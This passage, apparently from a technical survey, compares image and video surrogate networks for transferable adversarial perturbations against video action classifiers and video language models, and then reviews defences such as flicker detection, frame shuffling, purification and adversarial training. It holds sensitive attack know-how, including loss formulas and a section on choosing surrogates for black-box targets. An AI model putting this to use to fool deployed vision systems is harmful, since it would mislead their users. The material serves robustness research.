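| UCF-101, NL-101 | 7.67% | 29.70% | 13.61% | 33.42% | 60.1% |
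| UCF-101, SlowFast-101 | 9.16% | 40.35% | 18.81% | 42.57% | 66.1% |
| UCF-101, TPN-101 | 17.07% | 52.97% | 16.33% | 57.67% | 59.9% |

I2V scores highest in every row, but its lead over the best attack on the video surrogate ranges from 38 points with NL-101 on Kinetics-400 to 2 points with TPN-101 on UCF-101, and the 2-point lead is well within sampling error. TPN-101 is also a better surrogate than three of the four image networks. On the four Kinetics-400 targets used for TPN-101, I2V averages only 50.5% to 54.9% with AlexNet, SqueezeNet or VGG-16 (computed), less than a single FGSM step on TPN-101. So the older results favour a well-chosen image network over a video network, but they don't show that every image network is a better surrogate than every video network.

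With NL-101 and SlowFast-101 as surrogates, Temporal Translation beats BIM by 34 and 29 points on Kinetics-400, but by only 6 and 10 points on UCF-101. The original Temporal Translation paper reports gains of more than 30% for both surrogates. One difference is that the I2V experiments used consecutive UCF-101 frames, while the original paper describes taking every second frame. A one-frame shift therefore moves the clip half as far in time in the I2V experiments, but nobody has tested whether this accounts for the smaller gains.

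With TPN-101, Temporal Translation adds almost nothing on either dataset, and Wei and colleagues conclude that this network is less sensitive to temporal patterns. In the I2V supplement, however, they say TPN-101 is a strong surrogate because it captures motion better, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. If TPN-101 depends little on the position of frames in time, it may be a good surrogate because it processes frames more as an image network does. This would fit the Kinetics-400 results, where TPN-101 was among the easiest networks to fool with perturbations made on an image ResNet.

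### Feature fine-tuning

The attacks in the table differ in their objectives as well as their surrogates. BIM, FGSM and Temporal Translation raise the loss on the correct label, whereas I2V disturbs a middle layer. Wei and colleagues added a second stage to strengthen the attacks made on video surrogates. This stage, ILAF, is a fine-tuning method from the 2019 intermediate level attack.

ILAF starts from a finished perturbation and looks at the change it makes in a middle layer of the surrogate. Call this change d₁. It then searches for a new perturbation whose change d₂ points in a similar direction but is larger, by maximising

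cos(d₁, d₂) + α‖d₂‖/‖d₁‖

where the constant α sets how much size counts. The budget for the pixels stays the same.

*Toy example 8: a longer step in the same direction.* The clean features are (3, 4), and the classes have the same weights as in toy example 4, so the correct class scores 5 and its rival 0. A first attack changes the features by (1, −1), to (4, 3), but the correct class still leads 4.8 to 1.4. ILAF finds a perturbation that moves the features four times as far in the same direction, by (4, −4), to (7, 0). The rival now leads 5.6 to 4.2.

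The label still influences the result, because the first attack uses it to choose the direction. But the second stage no longer has to fit the surrogate's last layers, which are the most specific to that network.

The gain is large. In a 2023 rerun on Kinetics-400, Wang and colleagues compared TPN-101, the video surrogate, with DenseNet-121, their best single image network.

| Surrogate | Attack | Average success | Targets averaged |
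|---|---|---|---|
| TPN-101 | Momentum | 52.50% | 4 |
| TPN-101 | Momentum, then ILAF | 81.06% | 4 |
| TPN-101 | TAP | 67.75% | 4 |
| TPN-101 | TAP, then ILAF | 82.63% | 4 |
| DenseNet-121 | I2V | 81.69% | 6 |
| DenseNet-121 | Frame coupling | 84.00% | 6 |
| DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101 | Frame coupling | 85.50% | 6 |

The averages in the last rows again cover different targets, though Wang and colleagues take these rows as evidence that image surrogates can match and then beat the strongest video attack. The paper's rule excludes the two TPN networks from the TPN-101 averages but not from the image-surrogate averages, and these networks are the easiest targets for several image surrogates.

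Success rates against individual targets are public for the five other image surrogates, one of which is a four-network ensemble, but not for DenseNet-121. Leaving out the TPN targets lowers the five surrogates' averages for the frame-coupling attack by 1.2 to 5.6 points (computed). If the drop for DenseNet-121 is similar, its 84.00% would fall to between 78% and 83% on the targets used to test TPN-101. The fine-tuned TPN-101 attack therefore probably succeeds about as often as the DenseNet-121 attack, or slightly more often.

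The I2V paper's own comparison supports the same conclusion. Its image ensemble beat the fine-tuned video attacks in five of six combinations of video surrogate and dataset, losing only to TPN-101 on Kinetics-400. The margin was wide when the video surrogate was NL-101 or SlowFast-101.

ILAF improved the momentum attack on TPN-101 by almost 29 points without changing the surrogate. This gain is far larger than the gap between the best image and video attacks, so the objective may matter more than the kind of surrogate. The most direct test would be to run I2V's cosine objective on a middle layer of TPN-101, with the same optimiser and targets, but none of these papers reports it. Neither team applied ILAF to a perturbation made on an image network.

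### Universal perturbations from the two kinds of surrogate

Kim and colleagues made the same comparison for universal perturbations. They computed some perturbations on three video networks trained on UCF-101, using either a plain iterated attack or Temporal Translation. They computed others on an image ResNet-101, using either a universal version of I2V or their own method, BTC.

A video surrogate can beat universal I2V on average success rate over all six targets. On Kinetics-400, the Temporal Translation perturbation from SlowFast-101 averages 70.88%, against 65.90% for universal I2V with ImageNet photographs. But the 70.88% includes a 98.74% success rate against a target that is also a SlowFast-101, trained on Kinetics-400. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their UCF-101 networks from Kinetics-400 ones, so this target and the surrogate may share many of their weights as well as their design.

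The next table leaves out every target that shares the video surrogate's design. It compares each video surrogate, using the better of the two attacks, with the image surrogate on the same four targets (all averages are computed).

| Dataset and video surrogate | Best video-made perturbation | Universal I2V, ResNet-101 | BTC, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400, SlowFast-101 | 62.7% | 65.4% | 78.7% |
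| Kinetics-400, NL-101 | 59.2% | 72.8% | 85.2% |
| Kinetics-400, TPN-101 | 54.2% | 59.5% | 74.0% |
| UCF-101, SlowFast-101 | 32.3% | 34.7% | 56.4% |
| UCF-101, NL-101 | 21.0% | 28.9% | 49.8% |
| UCF-101, TPN-101 | 21.1% | 27.8% | 49.7% |

Universal I2V now has a higher success rate than the video surrogates in every row, by 2 to 14 points. BTC's lead is larger, but it adds noise and a temporal loss that were not used with the video surrogates, so universal I2V is the fairer comparison. The clips that the targets already misclassified probably inflate these rates too, but by about the same amount for image and video surrogates.

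The Temporal Translation video attack barely affected TPN-101, the surrogate it was run on. The network misclassified 6.88% of the attacked UCF-101 videos, compared with 6.4% of the clean ones. Perturbations that do not fool TPN-101 itself cannot be used to measure how well its perturbations transfer, so the TPN-101 rows use the plain iterated attack.

The omitted targets show that a video surrogate can be worthwhile when it shares the target's design. On UCF-101, the plain perturbation from NL-101 had a 56.19% fooling rate against NL-50, compared with 49.41% for BTC and 25.82% for universal I2V. From SlowFast-101 to SlowFast-50, the rate was 48.74%, level with BTC. But from TPN-101 to TPN-50 it was only 19.93%, while BTC reached 65.37% using an image ResNet.

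### Attacking networks built on an open video model

*From Pretrain to Pain* (AAAI 2026) describes the Transferable Video Attack, which uses an open video model to fool networks built on that model. The attack uses no labels or queries.

The attack works on embeddings, the feature vectors that the model outputs. Let zᵢ be the clean embedding of frame i and zᵢ′ the perturbed one. The attacker maximises the sum of three losses:

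1. The total absolute difference between the clean and perturbed embeddings.
2. A contrastive loss, which is high when a perturbed frame resembles other frames more than its own clean version.
3. The average of 1 − cos(zᵢ′, zᵢ₊₁′) over neighbouring frames. This is an adjacent-frame loss, like those in the image-based attacks, but on the features of a video model and with full weight.

The contrastive loss for frame i is

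−log [exp(zᵢ · zᵢ′/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ′/τ)]

and the attack averages it with a second version that swaps the clean and perturbed embeddings. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. Suppose a clean frame has a similarity of 0.9 to its own perturbed version and 0.8 to that of one other frame. With τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.31. If the attack lowers the first similarity to 0.7, the loss rises to 1.31. With τ = 0.01, the same change takes it from almost 0 to 10. Training normally minimises a loss of this kind to bring matching pairs together, while the attacker maximises it to drive them apart.

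The main test is temporal action detection, where a network must find each action in a long video and mark when it starts and ends. The surrogate is VideoMAE, and the budget is ε = 8. The table gives results on the THUMOS14 dataset as mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the network gets labels or times wrong.

| Detector | VideoMAE weights | Clean score | After plain iterated attack | After full attack with momentum |
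|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | unchanged | 50.40 | 7.59 | 0.12 |
| TriDet | unchanged | 49.85 | 6.94 | 0.44 |
| DyFADet | unchanged | 49.85 | 8.29 | 0.29 |
| AdaTAD | fine-tuned | 53.17 | 21.08 | 4.07 |

The first three detectors contain the surrogate with its weights unchanged, so the attacker has all of the target except the part that turns embeddings into detections. These results are close to white-box. AdaTAD is more informative because its developers fine-tuned the VideoMAE weights. Even there, a plain iterated attack cut the score by 60% (computed), whereas iterated attacks transferred very poorly between the unrelated video networks of 2021.

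The chain rule explains why fine-tuning offers little protection. A network's gradient is a product of its layers' derivatives, and fine-tuning changes each derivative. If the changes are small, the surrogate's gradient still approximates the target's. *From Pretrain to Pain* formally derives the mismatch between the two gradients and presents the contrastive loss as a remedy.

The contrastive loss contributes most. With the plain iterated attack, the average score over the four detectors is 10.98 when the attacker uses only the first loss. Adding the contrastive loss lowers it to 4.00, while adding the adjacent-frame loss instead lowers it only to 9.90. Using all three losses gives 3.32. Directly disturbing the similarity of neighbouring frames therefore adds little, even with a video model as surrogate.

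### Action questions, and the missing image baseline

The same paper tests action recognition by asking video language models multiple-choice questions. Each surrogate is a component of its target model. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that the attack made wrong.

| Surrogate | Target | Iterated | Iterated, with momentum | Transferable Video Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageBind | Video-LLaVA | 46.88% | 6.25% | 71.88% |
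| Q-Former | VideoChat2 | 58.93% | 66.07% | 57.14% |
| SigLIP | LLaVA-NeXT | 38.03% | 67.61% | 76.06% |

The full attack has the highest rate for two of the three targets. The first two rows appear to rest on only 32 and 56 questions, so the full attack's margins are about ±16 and ±13 points (computed). On MVBench, a broader set of video tasks, the full attack averaged 52.75% against LLaVA-NeXT, barely more than the momentum attack's 51.51%. The extra losses may add little once an attacker has the target's own encoder.

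None of these experiments includes I2V or any other attack through an ImageNet classifier. The third row uses an image encoder, but the target contains that encoder. X-Transfer and AnyAttack, two attacks built on image-language models, come closest to an independent image baseline. They changed 32.39% and 22.54% of LLaVA-NeXT's correct answers about actions, far fewer than the full attack with SigLIP did. However, X-Transfer uses a universal perturbation and AnyAttack uses a trained generator, so part of the gap comes from the attack method rather than the surrogate.

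The results therefore show that models built on open weights are seriously vulnerable, but not that a video surrogate beats an image surrogate against an action classifier trained independently.

### An image-language surrogate against video language models

*Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, also from AAAI 2026, compares both kinds of surrogate on the same targets. Its attack, I2V-MLLM, described earlier, uses BLIP-2 against four video language models. It disturbs the averaged image features and also attacks the Q-Former, which connects BLIP-2's image encoder to its language model. One loss term lowers the cosine similarity between the Q-Former's clean and perturbed outputs, and another lowers the similarity between the perturbed outputs and the caption that describes the correct answer.

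The key frame of each segment is its first frame, and the attacker copies that frame's perturbation to the rest of the segment. The number of segments is 30% of the number of frames, so a ten-second video at 30 frames per second has 90 segments of three or four frames.

This copying raises the average success rate on the MSVD-QA question set from 32.65% to 57.98%. Warping each perturbation to follow the movement in the video gives only 42.69%, perhaps because the warping distorts it. Blending the perturbations of neighbouring key frames gives 52.55%. This weakens the pattern, since two independent perturbations of ±16 cancel in half of the pixel values at the midpoint between the key frames.

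On the second question set, MSRVTT-QA, the abstract gives a success rate of 58.26%, but the results for the four targets average 60.76%.

For comparison, the researchers used each of the four video language models as a surrogate against the other three, perturbing the frames that the surrogate samples. They also ran the original I2V attack with CLIP's image encoder. The table gives the average success rate and fall in the target's accuracy, both computed from the published results, and excludes cases where the surrogate and the target are the same model.

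| Surrogate | Success, MSVD-QA | Fall in accuracy, MSVD-QA | Success, MSRVTT-QA | Fall in accuracy, MSRVTT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video language models | 14.0% | 1.5 points | 21.2% | −0.6 points |
| CLIP, with I2V | 35.8% | 8.2 points | 30.2% | 2.2 points |
| BLIP-2, with I2V-MLLM | 58.0% | 29.2 points | 60.8% | 15.5 points |

The accuracy columns are more trustworthy than the success rates, which count correct answers that become wrong but ignore wrong answers that become correct. A language model's answers can also change for reasons unrelated to the attack. For example, perturbations made on VideoChat had a 20.74% success rate against Video-LLaMA on MSVD-QA, yet Video-LLaMA's accuracy rose slightly, from 53.81% to 54.15%. Judged by accuracy, the video surrogates had almost no effect on other models, although the same attack changed 52% to 69% of the surrogates' own correct answers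 on that set. The perturbations overfit to their surrogates, as they did in 2021 with much smaller models.

Perturbations made on Video-LLaMA transfer poorly to other models, and perturbing only the sampled frames explains little of this. When the researchers copied the perturbations to the whole video, average success against the other three targets rose from 17.3% to 21.6% (computed), while I2V with CLIP averaged 35.6% on the same three.

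BLIP-2 has an added advantage as a surrogate because Video-LLaMA and VideoChat are built partly from its visual components. I2V-MLLM did best against these two models, with success rates of 74.91% and 63.09% on MSVD-QA. As the attack progressed, the similarity between clean and perturbed features fell together in BLIP-2 and in these targets, with a reported correlation of 1. Success rates were lower against Chat-UniVi and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, at 48.39% and 45.54%. The best video surrogate reached only 14.94% and 32.24% against them, even when its perturbations were copied to every frame. When the surrogate was LLaVA, an image-language model without a Q-Former, the average over all four targets was 47.92%.

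Perturbations made on the image-language surrogate also worked better when the task changed. The researchers reused perturbations made for question answering and had the target models caption the videos instead. I2V-MLLM's perturbations lowered Chat-UniVi's caption score from 59.64 to 22.04 out of 100, while white-box perturbations, computed on Chat-UniVi itself, lowered it to 25.62. The other three targets showed the same pattern. The white-box perturbations had fitted the question task closely, while I2V-MLLM had disturbed features that both tasks need.

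### Which surrogate for which target

The measurements suggest that a good image network, such as ResNet-101 or DenseNet-121, is a better surrogate than a video network for attacking an action classifier of unknown design and origin. The main exception is TPN-101 with ILAF, which is probably at least as good on Kinetics-400. But an attacker would have to pick TPN-101 in advance, and the other two video surrogates did much worse. DenseNet-121 is a safer choice because the attack needs no action labels or trained video network.

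If the attacker knows the target was fine-tuned from a particular open model, that model is the obvious surrogate, whether it takes images or clips. Knowing only the target's design is less useful. It helped with non-local networks and SlowFast, but not with TPN.

The evidence for these rules comes from convolutional classifiers from before 2022 and language models from 2023 to 2025. Comparing image and video surrogates on the transformer classifiers in use now would require one of each that shares no weights with the target, both attacked with the same feature loss. The comparison could also include an ensemble of the two, which none of these studies tried. Image and video networks probably overfit in different ways, so a perturbation that disturbs both might transfer better than one made on either alone.

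## Visibility, detection and defence

The budget ε limits how much each pixel value can change within a frame, but not how much the perturbation can change from one frame to the next. Two perturbations that look equally faint in still frames can therefore look quite different when the video plays. A defender can also check whether neighbouring frames are consistent, as they usually are in a real clip.

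None of the defence studies below reports testing against perturbations made with an image surrogate. Nearly all used white-box attacks on the video network, so their results may not hold for I2V.

### Flicker and the pixel budget

*Toy example 9: flicker at the same ε.* In a still scene, a pixel has the value 120 in every frame. One perturbation adds 16 each time, which gives 136, 136, 136. Another alternately adds and subtracts 16, which gives 136, 104, 136. Both stay within ε = 16, and any single frame looks about equally noisy. But the second perturbation makes the pixel change by 32 levels from each frame to the next, and the video shimmers if the whole picture changes this way.

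A constant perturbation can also be visible. When the camera moves, the pattern stays in place on the screen while the scene moves behind it, like dirt on a window.

I2V adds no flicker to a completely still clip, but when something in the clip moves, its perturbations can change from frame to frame. Adjacent-frame losses and BTC encourage such changes, though they act on features rather than directly on pixels.

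Pony, Naeh and Mannor measure the size and flicker of a perturbation separately in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*. Thickness is the perturbation's average size, and roughness is the average size of its change between successive frames. Their attack changes the colour of each frame uniformly, adding one offset to all its red values, one to all its green values and one to all its blue values. For a 90-frame clip, the attacker chooses 270 numbers, compared with 13.5 million if every value could change separately (computed). The perturbation adds no pattern to any frame, and a viewer may mistake it for a change in the lighting.

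The attack is optimised to fool the network while keeping β₁D₁ + β₂D₂ small. D₁ is the mean squared offset. D₂ is the sum of the mean squares of the offsets' first and second differences over time, so it penalises flicker and sudden spikes. For one clip of someone juggling, Pony, Naeh and Mannor computed one perturbation with only D₁ and another with only D₂, and both fooled I3D.

| Penalty used | Thickness | Roughness |
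|---|---|---|
| Size only (D₁) | 7.6 levels | 12.3 levels |
| Change over time only (D₂) | 19.0 levels | 5.6 levels |

They report that the second perturbation is less noticeable, although it is two and a half times as large and its average size exceeds the usual maximum of 16. The comparison uses a single clip, chosen because it was hard to attack, and people may notice uniform colour changes differently from the fine grain of a perturbation made on an image classifier. Still, it shows that a smaller pixel change is not always harder to see.

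Pony, Naeh and Mannor fooled I3D every time when they fitted their attack to each clip individually, using perturbations with an average thickness of 1.0%, or about 2.5 grey levels. Their universal version needed about 40 levels to succeed 93% of the time. They also played a universal pattern through a coloured light bulb in a real room, where people could see it.

The flicker experiments included a random control, which the image-to-video experiments lack. With offsets of up to 20% of the pixel range, random flicker fooled I3D 48.0% of the time, about half as often as the computed pattern. A pattern computed on the video network R(2+1)D fooled another, R3D, 74.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for random flicker. Much of the apparent transfer therefore came from the strength of the flicker alone.

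Some later work measures motion as well as pixel change. *ReToMe-VA* scores attacked clips on temporal flickering, motion smoothness and the consistency of the subject and background. Such scores would help compare I2V with BTC, since two attacks with the same ε could differ widely on them.

### Predicting a frame from its neighbours

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, use the agreement between neighbouring frames to detect attacks. Their detector works as follows.

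1. Estimate the optical flow between an earlier frame and the current one, meaning how far each part of the picture has moved.
2. Move the earlier frame's pixels along this flow to make a "pseudo frame", a prediction of the current frame.
3. Run the network on the pseudo frame and on the actual frame.
4. Compare the two outputs, and flag the frame if they differ too much.

In a clean clip, the two frames look much the same, so the outputs should be similar. A white-box perturbation is fitted to exact pixel values, so moving those pixels can spoil its effect.

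For action recognition, the detector replaces all the frames with pseudo frames and compares the network's outputs over the whole clip. It turns each set of outputs into a probability distribution, P for the actual clip and Q for the predicted one, and averages KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P), where

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

*Toy example 10: an inconsistent clip.* Suppose a network chooses between two actions. On a clean clip, it outputs (0.9, 0.1) for the actual frames and (0.8, 0.2) for the predicted ones, so the average divergence is 0.04. On an attacked clip, it outputs (0.1, 0.9) for the actual frames but still outputs (0.8, 0.2) for the predicted ones, because the prediction has removed the attack's effect. The average divergence is then 1.25, about 30 times as large.

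Xiao and colleagues tested the detector mostly on tasks where a network labels single frames: semantic segmentation (naming what each pixel shows), object detection and human pose estimation. They attacked each frame independently with two methods, Houdini and DAG. They report the AUC, the probability that the detector gives an attacked frame a higher inconsistency score than a clean one. It was at least 97% in every setting of the main tests, even when the attacker had also perturbed the earlier frames used for the prediction.

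In a further test they varied the perturbation budget and the number of earlier frames.

| Task | Earlier frames used | ε = 2 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Object detection | 1 | 98.3% | 88.3% | 83.5% |
| Object detection | 5 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.2% |
| Pose estimation | 1 | 98.4% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| Pose estimation | 5 | 98.7% | 98.6% | 96.7% |

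Larger perturbations were harder to detect, perhaps because more of their effect carries over from one frame to the next. Using five earlier frames restored most of the lost detection performance.

For action recognition, they used only the sparse white-box attack of Wei, Zhu and Su, on an image network followed by an LSTM. Across all tasks, they report detection rates above 95%, running times of 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, and almost no drop in detection when the attacker knew about the detector. A later detector, *PAT* (2021), flags a clip once it finds three suspicious frames. Its AUC was 94.2% on a mixture of sparse attacks and dense ones, which perturb many more frames.

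Like the attacks in the single-frame tests, I2V perturbs each frame independently, but it computes the perturbation on a different network from the one it attacks. A perturbation that transfers between networks may also still work after its pixels have moved. The pseudo frames would then produce the same wrong label as the real ones, and the detector would detect no conflict. Running AdvIT on clips attacked with I2V would show whether this happens.

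Detection alone doesn't recover the correct label. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) describes a similar detector that also repairs perturbed frames using clean neighbouring frames, but this repair is impossible if the attacker perturbs every frame. *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (2022) proposes adjusting the input until each frame matches the next when moved along the estimated motion.

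### Shuffling the frames

Hwang, Zhang and colleagues found that white-box perturbations depend on frame order, and used this to design a defence that needs no training. For each position in the clip, the defender picks a random starting frame up to h₁ places away and copies h₂ consecutive frames from there. With h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 3, for example, frames 14 to 16 might replace frames 10 to 12. Some frames may appear twice and others not at all. The network classifies ten clips shuffled this way, and the defender combines the results.

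The table gives accuracy on the same 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos as in the paper's other experiments. The attack is white-box and iterative, and is computed without taking the defence into account.

| Network | Clean, shuffled | ε = 4, no defence | ε = 4, shuffled | ε = 16, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 89.0% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 2.3% | 89.1% | 84.3% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 8.3% | 70.3% | 49.6% |
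| X3D | 90.8% | 1.8% | 37.6% | 10.3% |

Shuffling lowers clean accuracy by 2.3 to 11.9 points. The net loss could be smaller on unselected videos, because shuffling might also correct some wrong labels. The defence works worst for X3D, where a perturbation moved to a nearby frame keeps much of its effect.

These results depend on the attacker not anticipating the shuffling. The first version of the paper reported 97.6% accuracy for I3D against an attack designed for randomised defences, but the 2023 revision says that defending against an iterated attack of this kind "remains challenging". *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in tests on non-local and SlowFast networks. With ε = 4, accuracy under shuffling was 74% to 86% against PGD, but only 4% to 13% against an attack that took the defence into account. In the 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues,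 shuffling raised average accuracy under a white-box iterated attack from 5.2% to 5.3%.

Shuffling a clip's frames also gave little protection against Temporal Translation, whose perturbations depend less on their position in the clip. Accuracy was again only 4% to 13%, even when the attack was not adapted to the defence. An I2V perturbation moves with its frame, so shuffling may do little against it either.

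### Compression and simple filters

Compressing each frame as a JPEG hardly helped in the white-box tests by Jiang and colleagues, even though compression discards fine detail and so might remove part of a perturbation. Against PGD, accuracy on UCF-101 stayed at 8.9% for the non-local network and rose from 7.9% to 8.9% for SlowFast. Compression lowered accuracy on clean videos by at most 3 points.

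JPEG compresses each frame separately. Video formats such as H.264 store many frames as changes from their neighbours, so they might affect a flickering perturbation quite differently from a steady one. None of these defence studies tested such a format, although most video that people upload or stream is compressed with one.

Plinskiy and colleagues tested several other simple filters against white-box attacks with ε = 8. The table shows accuracy under attack, averaged over their video networks.

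| Defence | Iterated attack | Iterated attack with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Temporal median | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| Crop and resize | 9.2% | 16.1% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 22.5% |

The temporal median, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value from several frames, was worse than no defence. One possible reason is that the median keeps one frame's error in full, whereas averaging the frames would partly cancel errors of opposite sign. For example, if a still pixel is 16 levels too high or too low in each of three frames, the median is also off by 16.

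### Purification

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the clip reaches the classifier. Recent methods mostly use diffusion models, which generate pictures or video by removing noise step by step. DiffPure, originally designed for images, adds enough noise to cover the perturbation and then removes both. VideoPure uses a diffusion model trained on video and applies the noise predicted for the first frame to all the others. It classifies several partly cleaned versions of the clip and chooses the final label by vote.

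The extra information in a video seems to help with defence. When Jiang and colleagues ran DiffPure with a video diffusion model, accuracy on UCF-101 was 94.1% on clean clips and 72.3% under an attack that took the defence into account. Two image diffusion models, each tested separately and cleaning one frame at a time, gave 86.1% and 49.5% on clean clips, and 31.7% and 22.8% under attack. The video and image models also differ in other ways, so the use of time may not explain the whole gap.

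VideoPure reports high white-box accuracy, but the results are hard to interpret. On UCF-101 with a non-local network and ε = 16, accuracy was 73.3% when the attack ignored the defence and 100% when the attack accounted for it. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the perturbation that ignores it, so worst-case accuracy is at most 73.3%, and the 100% must reflect a weak attack.

*VideoPure* also contains the test closest to an image-to-video attack. Jiang and colleagues computed perturbations on a non-local network to attack SlowFast, and on SlowFast to attack the non-local network, using Temporal Translation with momentum and ε = 16. They name I2V as another attack of this kind but didn't test it. The table gives average accuracy over UCF-101 and Kinetics-400.

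| Defence | Accuracy on transferred perturbations |
|---|---|
| None | 32.3% |
| Frame shuffling | 33.3% |
| JPEG | 34.5% |
| DiffPure | 48.7% |
| VideoPure | 50.8% |

The first three rows are too close to rank, given that each average comes from about 400 attempts (computed). VideoPure recovered about 27% of the misclassified clips (computed), so roughly half of all the clips still had the wrong label. It took 8.5 seconds to run, compared with 37.8 for DiffPure.

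In *FMVP*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method that replaces a random part of the attacked video with noise and trains a network to fill in the gaps. The training loss gives more weight to broad shapes than to fine detail, where they expect most of the perturbation to lie. On UCF-101 and HMDB-51, they report over 87% accuracy against PGD and over 89% against CW, an attack that searches for very small perturbations.

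Two of FMVP's three versions are trained on examples of the attack they are meant to remove, and the third uses only random noise. Neither PGD nor CW examples come from an image surrogate, so none of the three would have been trained on I2V. FMVP can also serve as a detector, with an AUC of 0.98 for PGD but only 0.79 for CW.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the network itself. At each step, the developer computes perturbations against the current weights and trains the network to label the perturbed clips correctly. This takes a lot of computation for video. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Training for Video Action Recognition* (2022) criticised an earlier study for testing the defence only against weak attacks.

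*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by generating each perturbation in a single step. One-step training can make a network robust to single-step attacks but not to stronger ones. To prevent this, the method separates each clip into coarse shapes and fine detail, shifts the detail by a few frames, and recombines them. The labels stay the same, so the network learns to rely less on fine detail. Another loss term penalises the network for giving different answers to milder and stronger alterations of the same clip.

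On UCF-101 and HMDB-51, the adversarially trained networks averaged 41.05% accuracy under several strong attacks on video networks, 9.77 points more than with the earlier defence OUDefend. Training was nearly 490% faster. This accuracy is much lower than FMVP's, but the attacks were different. It may also be the more reliable figure, because an attacker can compute an adversarially trained network's gradients in the ordinary way, whereas a purifier can look strong because its gradients are hard to compute.

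Adversarial training might protect better against transferred perturbations than the 41% suggests. In the early transfer experiments between image networks, even the strongest attack rarely fooled an adversarially trained target. None of these studies tested an adversarially trained action network against perturbations made on an image classifier.
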